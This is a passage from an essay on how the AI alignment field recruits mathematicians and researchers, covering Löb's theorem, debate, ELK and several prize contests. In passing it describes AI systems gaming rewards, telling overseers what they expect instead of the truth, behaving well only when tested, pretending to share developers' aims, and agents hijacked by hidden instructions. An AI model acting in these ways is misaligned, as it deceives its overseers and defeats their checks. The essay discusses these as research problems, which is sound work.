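2. If PA proves ψ, then it proves "if PA proves ψ, then φ". It can also check the proof of ψ, so it proves that PA proves ψ. Putting these together, it proves φ. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. The theorem assumes that PA proves □φ → φ. So PA proves □ψ → φ.
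4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ, and hence also □ψ.
5. From □ψ and step 3, PA proves φ.

Giving the agent an extra axiom that whatever PA proves is true solves only part of the problem. The agent can then trust a successor that uses PA alone, but that successor lacks the extra axiom, so it cannot trust another agent like itself. With ten layers of such axioms, the agent could have a line of ten successors, but each would have weaker axioms than its parent, whereas a system that improves itself should get stronger.

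At the November 2012 workshop, Christiano proposed using probabilities instead. A famous theorem of Alfred Tarski's rules out a consistent system of this kind that correctly defines its own truth. Christiano asked whether a system could at least describe its own probabilities almost correctly. Let P assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. The requirement is that for all fractions a and b,

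if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

P is certain about its own probabilities to any finite precision. Christiano and his colleagues proved that such a P exists, using a fixed-point theorem like the ones economists use to show that markets have equilibrium prices.

A paradoxical sentence shows how this avoids contradiction. Let L be the sentence "P(L) is less than 0.5".

- If P(L) were 0.4, P would be certain that P(L) lies between 0.3 and 0.5. That would make it certain of L, so P(L) would be 1.
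- If P(L) were 0.6, P would be certain that P(L) lies between 0.5 and 0.7. That would make it certain that L is false, so P(L) would be 0.
- If P(L) is exactly 0.5, there is no contradiction. P is certain that P(L) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or in any narrower range around 0.5, but it gives even odds to the value being slightly below 0.5.

A mathematician can enjoy this result without knowing anything about AI. It comes surprisingly close to something Tarski had shown to be impossible, it can be stated in one line, and its proof uses familiar tools. Baez wrote about it on his blog in early 2013, months before he came to a workshop. Muehlhauser told Open Philanthropy that Christiano had just presented the latest version at Harvard and was preparing it for a journal.

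It was much less clear that the result would help make AI safe. The theorem shows that P exists but gives no practical way to compute it, and someone would still have to design an agent that used these probabilities to approve a successor. Steinhardt also disputed the starting point, because he did not think the field generally recognised a system's reasoning about itself as an important problem.

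Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, asked a related question in the same discussion: if an AI were made of many modules, some of them neural networks for vision, at what level would the system's overall goals begin to matter? Yudkowsky said he was fairly comfortable with statistical methods for perception. He worried about changes a system makes to itself, because one mistake could permanently alter its purpose, and about the jump from testing to operating as a superintelligence. A policy that has worked 10,000 times in simulation may still fail in the real world, where conditions differ.

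Yudkowsky's worry still applies to current AI systems, but the Löb problem mostly does not. Developers train and test a new model without requiring a proof first, and their existing models don't require one either. The obstacle arose because the translation replaced "trust" with "prove".

Soares defended such work as a way to remove confusion about basic ideas such as "optimisation", and said that solutions need not tell anyone directly how to build a safe system. He admitted that most people outside MIRI would probably consider the research of academic interest only. He had come across a solution to the original version of the successor problem while working on something else. He said a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually, because he was not spending much time writing papers.

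### Steinhardt's advice and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Steinhardt thought MIRI could attract more researchers by starting from concerns they already had. In the published notes of his January 2014 conversation with Muehlhauser (MIRI, 2014), he said that differences in culture and communication were probably a bigger obstacle than researchers' unfamiliarity with the arguments. He would begin with the harm that badly engineered systems cause, then argue that engineers need to learn how to avoid unacceptable software errors because people increasingly rely on autonomous systems.

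He mainly advised showing researchers a clearly identified "next core difficulty" rather than arguing that a whole area matters in the long term. He also wanted a measure of progress. Besides the work on formal requirements described earlier, he suggested finding more flexible ways to verify software and building tools for interpreting what a system has learned.

Researchers could work on the rewritten problems without first accepting MIRI's views about superintelligence. When Steinhardt looked at MIRI's website, one of the first things he saw was the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. He disagreed with it but still thought AI safety was very important. A website that opens with its most controversial claims will put off people who might agree with the rest.

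Muehlhauser had already drafted a pitch like this, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people disliked it because they expected it to lead researchers into work of hardly any value. He thought it would appeal to more researchers than an argument about self-improving superintelligence, but that it might be hard to get them interested in the problems Yudkowsky thought useful this way. He could accept that because he was less sure than Yudkowsky which problems those were. Someone with a firm view about what matters has less reason to favor a broader pitch.

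*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) took much the same course. Steinhardt, Amodei and Christiano wrote it with three other machine-learning researchers: Chris Olah, John Schulman and Dan Mané. They defined their subject as accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. Their running example was a cleaning robot, which could go wrong in five ways:

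- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking:** its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight:** its owner has no time to check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits that it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

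The paper suggested experiments for each problem. A doctoral student could start one the following week, and reviewers would know how to judge the result. Researchers didn't need an opinion about superintelligence to work on the problems, although all five could be much worse in a more capable system.

*Concrete Problems* became one of the most cited papers in AI safety, and its terms are now common in machine learning. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind built a set of small computer games, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, to test AI agents on several of its problems. This is good evidence that the framing attracted attention, but weaker evidence that people changed what they worked on, because researchers already studying safe exploration and distributional shift could cite the paper and carry on with the same work.

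The games also show how a testable version of a problem can be easier than the original. Their designers kept a second score, hidden from the AI, that measured whether it had behaved as they intended. They could write that score because each game had only a few objects. Outside the games, nobody knows how to write down everything a robot should avoid disturbing.

### Levine's invitation to mathematicians

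The most ambitious invitation to pure mathematicians is a survey that Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, published in September 2026, when many of them were worried about AI's effect on their profession. Levine sorted the survey by field so that readers can turn straight to their own. Each section explains why its subject matters for safety, presents at least one theorem, and ends with open problems that a working mathematician can attempt with no background in AI safety. The survey contains eight such problems, and a public repository called MAIS (Math for AI Safety) contains many more. The repository has eight research agendas and accepts solutions, corrections and new problems.

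| Field | Question about AI | One of Levine's open problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | Can AI agents that read each other's code cooperate? | How long are the proofs that two such programs need to find? |
| Probability | What does an agent believe about the world? | How many experiments does it take to work out an agent's model of the world from its choices? |
| Algebra | What concepts has a neural network learned? | When does a common search method find the right concepts, and when does it merge two into one? |
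| Analysis | Has a system learned the goal its designers intended? | How likely is a small network to learn "move right" instead of "go to the coin"? |

The logic problem comes from the MIRI workshops, and Löb's theorem plays a more helpful role in it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate itself.

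Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof in PA, each program will eventually find it and cooperate, which makes φ true. PA proves this implication, □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem it also proves φ. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. As Levine notes, FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, provided that PA proves only true statements about what the programs do.

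Real programs cannot search for proofs forever, so Levine asks how long a proof they must be prepared to look for. Cooperation is possible in theory, and a good upper limit would show how much searching is enough to achieve it. The first exercise is to run the search for two particular programs in a simple logical system and record when they begin to cooperate. This fits Steinhardt's advice well, since the next step is obvious and anyone can check an answer.

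Other mathematicians have made a similar appeal to taste. In a 2026 essay, alkjash writes that parts of alignment are as beautiful as anything in pure mathematics, and gives cooperation through Löb's theorem as an example. Alkjash also responds to the complaint that AI research is just ugly linear algebra, arguing that AI systems can now do the matrix calculations, so people's main remaining contribution may be choosing good questions and elegant definitions.

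AI also did much of the writing of Levine's problems. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 produced about 200 pages of them in one night while Levine slept. GPT-5.6 Sol then checked whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety, and the ones that passed became the start of the repository. Rewriting now takes far less human effort than it did in 2013, when Yudkowsky had to write MIRI's first list himself. However, relevance is the hardest of the three criteria to judge, and a problem can be plausibly relevant without being useful.

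The project produced its first notable result before many mathematicians could have heard of it. While checking the FairBot problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in a published proof by Andrew Critch, who had extended Löb's theorem to programs with limited time. Critch corrected his theorem's assumptions, and other researchers proved a version of it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It is too early to count how many mathematicians the repository has brought into alignment.

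Levine advises readers to choose a problem "whose language already feels like home" and reduce it to the simplest interesting case. This makes it easier to switch subjects. But researchers who drift away from a problem do much the same thing, so whoever wrote the problem is mostly responsible for keeping the work relevant.

### The AI Security Institute's search for theorists

AISI tries to keep its research problems relevant to alignment by deriving them from a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system would be safe. In a 2025 LessWrong post, AISI's alignment team explained that it starts with a proposal for aligning AI and sketches a safety case for the resulting system. The team tries to express each gap in the sketch as a well-defined question in an existing field. It then looks for specialists in that field who do not yet work on alignment, and funds them.

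The team's first safety case is about debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. For example, they might argue about a proof with a million steps, which is too long for any judge to read. One system says the proof is correct, and the other, the critic, says it contains a mistake. The judge asks the critic which half the mistake is in, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, only one step is left, and the judge can check it.

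Theorists can describe this idea in terms of computational complexity. A problem counts as easy here if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) recounts the original result that a judge who can solve only easy problems can use debate to certify answers to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most theorists believe it is much larger than the class of easy problems.

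Debate has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. The halving procedure works only if the honest system knows where the mistake is, but a dishonest system may be able to quickly produce a long argument containing a mistake that the honest system would need an impractical amount of time to find. To deal with this, AISI's researchers helped design a newer form of debate in which a "prover" breaks a claim into smaller ones and an "estimator" judges how likely each is to be true.

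The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* page lists questions about the new method that a specialist could start on immediately. For instance, the existing proof that a good estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. The institute suspects this is unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample. Another question is whether the method can work if the estimator has less computing power than it currently needs.

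AISI's alignment team thinks there are enough such questions to occupy ten times as many theorists as work on alignment now. It says most of the questions are modular, so a researcher can understand and solve one without knowing the whole safety case. MIRI took a different approach, and Muehlhauser learned from its workshops that participants had to keep asking how an AI would use their answer. AISI asks that question itself and gives theorists only the problem that remains, so they are unlikely to catch a mistake in its safety case.

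AISI presents its problems much as Levine does. *Our priority research areas* arranges them by discipline and suggests that readers skip to their own. It also warns that the amount of detail on a subject mostly reflects what AISI and its collaborators happen to have studied, not how important the subject is.

Specialists have responded. In August 2025 Geoffrey Irving of AISI invited users of Lean to a conference that October. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, said a core aim was to get more experts in theory and software verification, including newcomers, working on safety. AISI's Alignment Project attracted the more than 800 applications described earlier. According to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI invited 101 of the applicants to submit full proposals and helped them explain how their work would reduce risk.

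The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, leading experts on how rules and information shape people's behaviour. Their project applies tools from that research to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will test whether a training method that Silverstein helped develop makes AI systems more predictable. These are strong recruits, but they could join because the questions suited methods they already had, so their participation is weak evidence of whether AISI could have moved them to a problem that needed different methods.

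Theorists have also continued to improve on debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) introduces a method that handles the same class of problems as the prover and estimator but is simpler to run and analyse. A research community that keeps simplifying its own results can make steady progress on a well-stated question. MIRI's successor problem never attracted a community of comparable size.

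### Is the rewritten problem still the right one?

The most serious objection to these efforts is that the central parts of alignment are not yet mathematical. Soares wrote in 2018 that stating a problem precisely is half the work of solving it, and that researchers did not yet know how to state this one. If he was right, any problem that can be stated precisely now is either peripheral to alignment or a guess at what the central problem will be. AISI's alignment team admits that many problems on its own list are not yet concrete enough to work on. It also warns that the field tends to concentrate on problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and to neglect others that matter more.

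Decision theory is a good example of the difficulty. An agent that reasons about its own choices may need to work out what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. No such situation exists to study, so somebody first has to decide what properties a sensible answer should have. That is a philosophical question, and a mathematician who picks properties for convenience may prove a good theorem that doesn't address the original problem.

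Levine's coin problem has a similar gap. In the original experiment, an AI played a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. It learned to move right, and kept doing so when the experimenters moved the coin. Levine reduces the game to one dimension and asks for the probability that a small network will learn the wrong rule. An answer would be valuable, because nobody can currently predict which rule training will produce. But the problem gives the intended goal in advance as "go to the coin", and nobody can state the goal that exactly for most things people want from AI.

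A reader of the AISI post raised a harder case, the team's aim of protecting debate from human judges who are systematically wrong about certain questions. The reader asked which errors would not count as systematic if the model of the judge were detailed enough. On this view, some concepts expand to cover the whole alignment problem, and researchers cannot define them first and apply them later. An AISI researcher replied that the team could assume only that judges are wrong about some small, unknown fraction of questions, and have the system report uncertainty when those errors could change the answer. The researcher conceded that this is still a big assumption about people. But it is weaker than assuming that their errors are random, and it suggests specific changes to the method.

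That exchange supports the case for rewriting problems early. When a problem is stated precisely, critics can identify the assumption they reject, and someone can then try to weaken it. Soares pointed out that Michael Faraday understood a great deal about electromagnetism without being able to formalise it, and that others could build on his understanding much more easily once James Clerk Maxwell had put it into equations. AISI similarly hopes for concepts that do for AI safety what entropy did for information theory. If they are right, finding the right definitions is a large part of the research, and mathematicians are among the best people at inventing definitions.

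AISI's attempt to define honesty is a good example. Current theorems about debate aim at correct answers, but when nobody can answer a question with certainty, the most we can ask of an AI is its sincere best guess. AISI's initial proposal is roughly that an AI is honest if no simple circuit can do much better than chance at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The idea is that if the AI knew when it was wrong, some fairly simple calculation should be able to detect this. A theorist who looks for counterexamples to this definition and proposes a better one would be working on a central problem.

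Mathematicians need to be willing to do this kind of work, which is less comfortable than proving a stated theorem. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Xiaoyu He, who thinks that many unsolved problems in AI safety are mathematical, but that mathematicians cope with heavy subjects by concentrating on "enticing little puzzles". If he is right, mathematicians will work on an attractive puzzle whether or not the answer matters, so the number of recruits is a poor measure of how well the problem was translated.

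It is more encouraging when recruits start to question how a problem was rewritten for them. The original analysis of debate assumed that the AI systems could already solve the problem and would play the game perfectly. AISI's alignment team lists this as a gap, since it needs some reason to believe that training will produce such players. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* goes further and argues that learning should be central to any theory of how people can oversee more capable AI. The theorists who wrote it are working on a problem that others had made attractive to them, and they are asking for a messier version, closer to how developers build AI systems.

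## Prizes for solutions

A funder with a precise question can offer a prize for the answer instead of hiring somebody to look for it. The funder doesn't have to judge researchers in advance, so a mathematician whom nobody would nominate for a grant can still enter an open contest. The funder also doesn't pay for failed attempts, so a prize costs very little if nobody succeeds, unlike the multimillion-dollar contracts proposed for Tao.

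The entrants take on the risk instead. A researcher has reason to enter if

chance of winning × prize + interest + career value ≥ hours of work × value of an hour

Suppose a researcher values an hour at $100, and an entry would take 200 hours and have a 5% chance of winning. A funder could hire this researcher for $20,000. If the work doesn't interest the researcher or help their career, a prize would have to be $400,000 to be worth as much on average, and more if the researcher dislikes gambling. But someone who has already written a suitable paper can enter in about an hour, so a $2,000 prize is enough for them. Small prizes therefore attract mostly people who have already done the work or would have done it anyway.

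Prizes work best when everyone can agree on whether an entrant has succeeded. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven mathematical problems, and mathematicians can check a proof. Even so, the money may not have mattered much. Grigori Perelman, the first person to earn one of these prizes, turned it down, and the problems were already famous. Alignment problems rarely have that prestige, and experts often disagree about what counts as good work on them.

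### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, two regular writers on LessWrong, opened a contest funded by Paul Christiano. They accepted technical, philosophical and strategic ideas about alignment, including blog posts. *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) reports more than 40 entries, calls the contest a success, and triples the planned $5,000 in awards. Three more rounds followed.

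| Round | Entries | Prizes | Total paid | Average per entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November–December 2017 | just over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | about $370 |
| January–April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April–June 2018 | from 12 people | 2 | $10,000 | $833 per person |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The four rounds paid out $60,000 in all, not the $50,000 sometimes quoted.

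Entries fell by three-quarters while the average reward per entry rose more than fivefold. Entrants couldn't know how many rivals they would have, but the decline is hard to explain by money alone. After the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) suspected that two and a half months was too short, so they gave entrants until the end of the year and limited each person to one entry. Only ten entries came in, and the organisers ended the prize because participation had slowed from round to round.

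In the discussion that followed, one of the organisers said that the prize had offered little money or prestige, and that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. Ten times the money might have brought growth, but the organiser expected it to attract mostly bad entries. More prestige would have been better, but it was hard to create, and each fall in entries reduced it. The organiser also admitted that running a project that wasn't growing was not fun.

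Some readers thought beginners had entered the early rounds and then given up because the winning entries looked too polished to compete with. The list of winners makes this plausible. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, both of MIRI, each won in three rounds, and Alexander Turner, a doctoral student, won in two. Together they had a share in 8 of the 17 prizes.

### Did the prize cause the work?

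Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, a leading theorist of general AI, was the best-known academic among the winners. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave him and Tom Everitt first prize in the second round for a paper on how AI agents that learn from rewards can become misaligned. A reader objected that the paper was 67 pages long and already in progress, so the $5,000 had not produced any new work.

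Christiano's own money was at stake, but he did not want to restrict the prize to work that would not otherwise have happened. In the long term, he wanted people doing good alignment research to be reliably well funded. He also pointed out that such a rule would force every winner to make it look as though the prize had made a difference, and that nobody could easily check whether it had. Everitt said that the recognition mattered more than the money.

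The prize did influence some of what people wrote. Garrabrant's winning essay from the first round was about the ways a measure can fail once someone optimises for it. The draft had sat about 20% finished for months, and Garrabrant said that it would probably have stayed unfinished without the prize, and that finishing it led to several more public posts. Kosoy won the third round with an essay explaining her research agenda, and thought that without the prize she would probably have written it much later or not at all. She is usually reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem. Academic journals encourage the same reluctance, so the prize may have been most useful for paying for explanations that other incentives discourage.

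It is much less clear that the prize brought anyone into the field. After the last round, a LessWrong reader observed that none of the winners seemed to have had a full-time project other than alignment. They either worked on it already or had financial support that let them concentrate on it.

Turner replied that this was not true of him. During the third round he was taking courses and doing research on the computational design of molecules, and he had to teach for part of the year because he had no research funding. He developed his winning idea in his spare time, working about 5–10 hours a week for several months. The idea was to give an AI a list of acceptable kinds of change, so that it would avoid side effects such as breaking a vase. Turner traced the idea to his first hour of thinking about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

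The reader's generalisation was therefore too strong, but Turner's case does not show that a prize can recruit someone uninterested. The prize rewarded a move into AI safety that he was already trying to make. He had developed the idea for an application to an AI safety research centre at Berkeley and extended it for a statistics course, and he thought about it on walks, in the shower and when bored in class.

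This exchange persuaded one of the organisers that a prize for the best work was not the best use of money, and that beginners needed small, gradual rewards, perhaps a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. Another reader defended the prize, arguing that it might have to reward established people for a year or more before promising newcomers believed the money would still be there when they finished. The prize's four rounds in 14 months were too few to test this argument.

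### A contest on eliciting latent knowledge

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, ran a much larger contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to report what it knows.

ARC's usual example is a diamond in a vault. An AI watches the vault through a camera and predicts what will happen next. A thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal calculations may reflect the theft, but a person watching the video would think the diamond was safe. ARC wants to train a second program, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions about the diamond truthfully.

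The obvious approach is to train the reporter on cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- A direct translator reports what the AI's calculations imply about the diamond.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the camera would believe, and reports that.

An AI that tells the truth and one that tells people what they think is true give different answers only when the person would be wrong, and people cannot correctly label such cases for training. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that removing the trainers' mistakes doesn't help, because training only on correct answers still doesn't favor the truthful AI.

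Nobody knew how to recognise a complete solution, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged proposals by counterexample. An entrant described a training method, and ARC looked for a possible situation in which the method would produce a human simulator. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the situations that had defeated every method ARC had thought of. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if it handled all of them, even if ARC then defeated it with a new one. ARC offered up to $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat.

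For example, several entrants noticed that a direct translator's answers vary more than a human simulator's, because the translator answers differently about a safe diamond and a stolen one even if the camera picture is the same. They suggested rewarding reporters for varied answers. But a reporter could get this reward by choosing at random among the situations a person would consider possible. ARC had already listed that counterexample, so the best of these proposals received only an honorable mention.

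Sam Marks found a better approach. Suppose the thief raises the screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. A human simulator would suddenly switch from reporting a theft to reporting a safe diamond, although almost nothing had changed in the vault. A direct translator would keep reporting the theft. So perhaps training should penalise reporters for sudden changes of answer. ARC replied that a tiny change in an AI's internal state might represent a large change in the world, just as adding the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, so an honest reporter might also have to change its answer suddenly.

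This was a new counterexample, so the approach earned a prize. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $20,000 for Marks, the largest award in a first batch totaling $70,000.

### What $274,000 bought

The contest drew 197 proposals, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. No prize came close to the $50,000 ARC had offered for the best ideas.

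The average payment was about $1,390 per proposal. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated that he had spent 20–30 hours on the contest. If that was typical, entrants earned about $46–70 an hour on average, less than the $100 an hour at which the researcher in the example above values their time. Karnofsky's own proposals would have won $15,000, or $500–750 an hour, but he sat on ARC's board and could not accept a prize.

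Only 16% of proposals won a full prize. Before the results, one person who co-wrote ARC's report on the problem had guessed that someone with a similar background could have a 50% chance of winning $5,000 after about 20 hours' work. Many entrants probably spent less time or were less prepared. Karnofsky had almost no formal technical education, but he had often talked to Christiano about alignment. He also said much of the time felt like leisure, and that his main aim was to understand why the problem was hard.

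The work was cheap for ARC. At 25 hours per proposal, the contest produced about two and a half years of full-time work for the price of one or two well-paid researchers. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the proposals, and several contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and ARC admitted that it had underestimated how much the proposals would overlap.

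Judging was also harder than the rule about counterexamples suggests. ARC had to decide whether a counterexample was new or an old one in another form. It acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, used slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and left some mistakes uncorrected for lack of time.

*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* says that ARC, which had only two researchers at the time, ran the contest mostly to find people it might hire. Someone at ARC thought that a person with a technical degree and no background in alignment who could produce a decent proposal in about 30 hours would be a fairly good fit for the field. The contest was therefore a paid trial open to anyone, and ARC could learn even from a proposal that failed.

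Some winners went on to alignment careers. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another, later joined ARC. Marks was a doctoral student in mathematics, and another winner, Adam Jermyn, was an astrophysicist; both later worked on alignment at Anthropic. Nobody knows what they would have done without the contest, and Hilton was already a researcher at OpenAI. Other winners, such as Abram Demski of MIRI and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, had worked on alignment for years.

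### Prizes for benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, offered prizes for benchmarks instead of solutions in its SafeBench competition. Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing AI systems and measuring progress. Steinhardt had told Muehlhauser in 2014 that a good measure of progress would attract researchers, so a successful benchmark might be worth more than a single solution.

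In 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* announced the results of a competition for safety benchmarks. The competition drew nearly a hundred submissions and awarded $250,000 in three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how useful progress on it would be, and how easily researchers could evaluate the results.

Established academics did win this contest. One top prize went to Cybench, which tests whether AI systems can carry out professional-level hacking tasks. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* credits Cybench to a student team whose advisers included the computer scientists Percy Liang and Dan Boneh. The US and UK government AI institutes and Anthropic had already used it to test leading models. Another top prize went to AgentDojo, which tests whether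 attackers can hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the data they read. Its creators at Invariant and ETH Zurich had already presented it at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference, according to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*.

These teams had good reasons to build their benchmarks without a prize, because they could publish them at leading conferences and other researchers wanted to use them. The prize might have encouraged them to start or to put in more work, but the published results would look much the same if it had only led them to enter benchmarks they would have built anyway. Most of the winning benchmarks dealt with hacking, misuse or attacks on AI systems. Only a couple were close to the central problems of alignment, including one that tests whether researchers can detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

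### A contest that a computer can judge

In 2026 ARC launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants write a program that receives the internal numbers of a small, randomly generated neural network and predicts the network's average output, using at most a fixed number of calculations. A computer scores each program by the average squared error of its predictions.

There are two broad ways to do this. To find the average roll of a die, for instance, one can roll it a thousand times or calculate the average from the numbers on its faces. ARC wants methods of the second kind, because running an AI many times may miss rare but dangerous behaviour. If a system misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. A highly capable system might also recognise a test and behave well during it. ARC hopes to start with random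 networks and later extend its methods to trained ones.

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says its earlier prizes were "more pedagogical or less central" to its research. By 2026, ARC thought people could make progress on some of its core problems by improving a clear score. Entrants did not need to be interested in alignment, and ARC encouraged them to use AI. One entrant reported that AI tools had done most of the work and that he had felt "kind of worthless".

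Automatic scoring removed the inconsistency of human judges, but it rewarded methods other than the ones ARC preferred. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries in the first phase mostly used variations on sampling. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep so that ARC's preferred methods would be more competitive. They also banned all calculations that the scoring software could not count.

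The score gave competitors little reason to explain their methods either. *A technique census of Phase 1*, written by an entrant, cites a competitor who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the competitor's own. Nearly all of those 864 were undocumented. The census concludes that prizes for scores reward competitors for staying silent, while prizes for contributions reward them for publishing. This is the multitask problem again, since ARC could measure accuracy but mainly wanted understanding.

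The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that most improved ARC's understanding. A method's score also counts towards these prizes, but ARC awards them at its own discretion, so part of the contest still depends on expert judgement. The two phases offered $150,000 altogether, with the final winners due on 15 November 2026. How useful the winning methods are for alignment will depend on whether they also work on trained networks, which the contest does not test.

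Other funders have looked for alignment questions whose answers they can check. *Martian Interpretability Challenge* describes a $1 million prize for explaining how AI models work. The prize focuses on models that write code, partly because people can test code.

### Did prizes attract established outsiders?

The alignment contests attracted plenty of attention, some useful partial ideas and a few people early in their careers. There is no clear case of a senior academic changing subject to win one. Hutter and the Stanford and ETH Zurich teams won with work they had already begun or published, as one would expect when prizes are small.

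Some people also won prizes in more than one contest. The AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions and gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*. Thane Ruthenis, who won $11,000 for work on systems that learn a different goal from the intended one, had also won a prize in the ELK contest. Repeat winners are useful to a field with few researchers, but they are not the outsiders that alignment organisations have struggled to recruit.

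The judging may have put some outsiders off. One forum commenter predicted that established machine-learning researchers would be suspicious of a contest with large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from the small alignment community, even if the decisions were fair. A professor can decide whether a mathematical problem is worth attempting without knowing who will judge the answer, but that decision is harder when success depends partly on the judges' views about alignment.

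Prizes can redirect outsiders when the task is clear and the result is easy to check. The ARC Prize (unrelated to the Alignment Research Center) offers money for AI systems that solve visual puzzles people find fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) counted 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in 2025, and research paper submissions rose from 47 to 90. After the 2024 contest, ARC Prize reported that at least seven startups had shifted their priorities to work on the puzzles. The prize fund was about $1 million, but the startups also had a commercial reason to want AI that reasons better, so an equally clear alignment problem might not attract them.

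A much larger alignment prize might tempt people who ignored the earlier ones. A 5% chance of winning $10 million is worth $500,000 on average, enough to pay the researcher in the earlier example for 5,000 hours. Supporters of a contest this large have acknowledged that the main obstacle is finding a question worth that much money. They suggested gathering alignment researchers to write candidate questions and surveying the intended entrants to find out which ones interest them.

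## Attempts to oblige researchers and companies to contribute

Researchers can ignore a prize, and nearly all senior academics have ignored the alignment prizes. Some funders, conference organisers and campaigners have instead tried to oblige researchers and companies to do or fund safety work, through contracts, grant conditions, professional rules, public pledges or moral appeals.

An obligation has little force unless someone can check that the other party has met it. A funder can check that a mathematician spent a year on a project, that a company paid the money it promised, or that a paper includes a required paragraph. Nobody can check whether the mathematician thought hard about the right question. Obligations might therefore secure time, money or disclosure, but not insight. Experience in AI safety mostly fits this prediction, although obligations have sometimes produced inventions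 in other fields.

### A fellowship that needs an adviser's promise

Since 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded students through a fellowship named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Under its *Technical PhD Fellowships*, a student at an American, British or Canadian university receives tuition for five years, $40,000 a year for living expenses and a total of $10,000 for research expenses.

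In return, the student must work on AI existential safety, meaning research on how AI could permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential and how to prevent this. The original terms also required an adviser's confirmation of support for this research and a yearly progress report of about a page. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* pay $80,000 a year for similar work. Postdoctoral applicants need a mentor who commits in writing to support their safety research, according to *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*, a notice from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

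The institute tried to rule out relabelling by listing work that does not automatically qualify for the fellowship, such as preventing collisions between self-driving cars or making AI systems more competent in general. But either can qualify as part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk, and a professor who wants a funded student can probably help write such a plan.

One critic, in an online discussion of research funding, made a similar point about the adviser's promise. The critic thought it reasonable, even necessary, to ask for one, but expected professors to promise whatever brought in the money. The critic knew about a dozen professors on the institute's list of sympathetic academics, and guessed that one or two of them would happily support a student exploring truly new approaches. Another participant could recommend three or four, as long as they agreed in advance that the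 student would not have to publish. These are guesses by two people with demanding standards, and nobody seems to have asked the professors.

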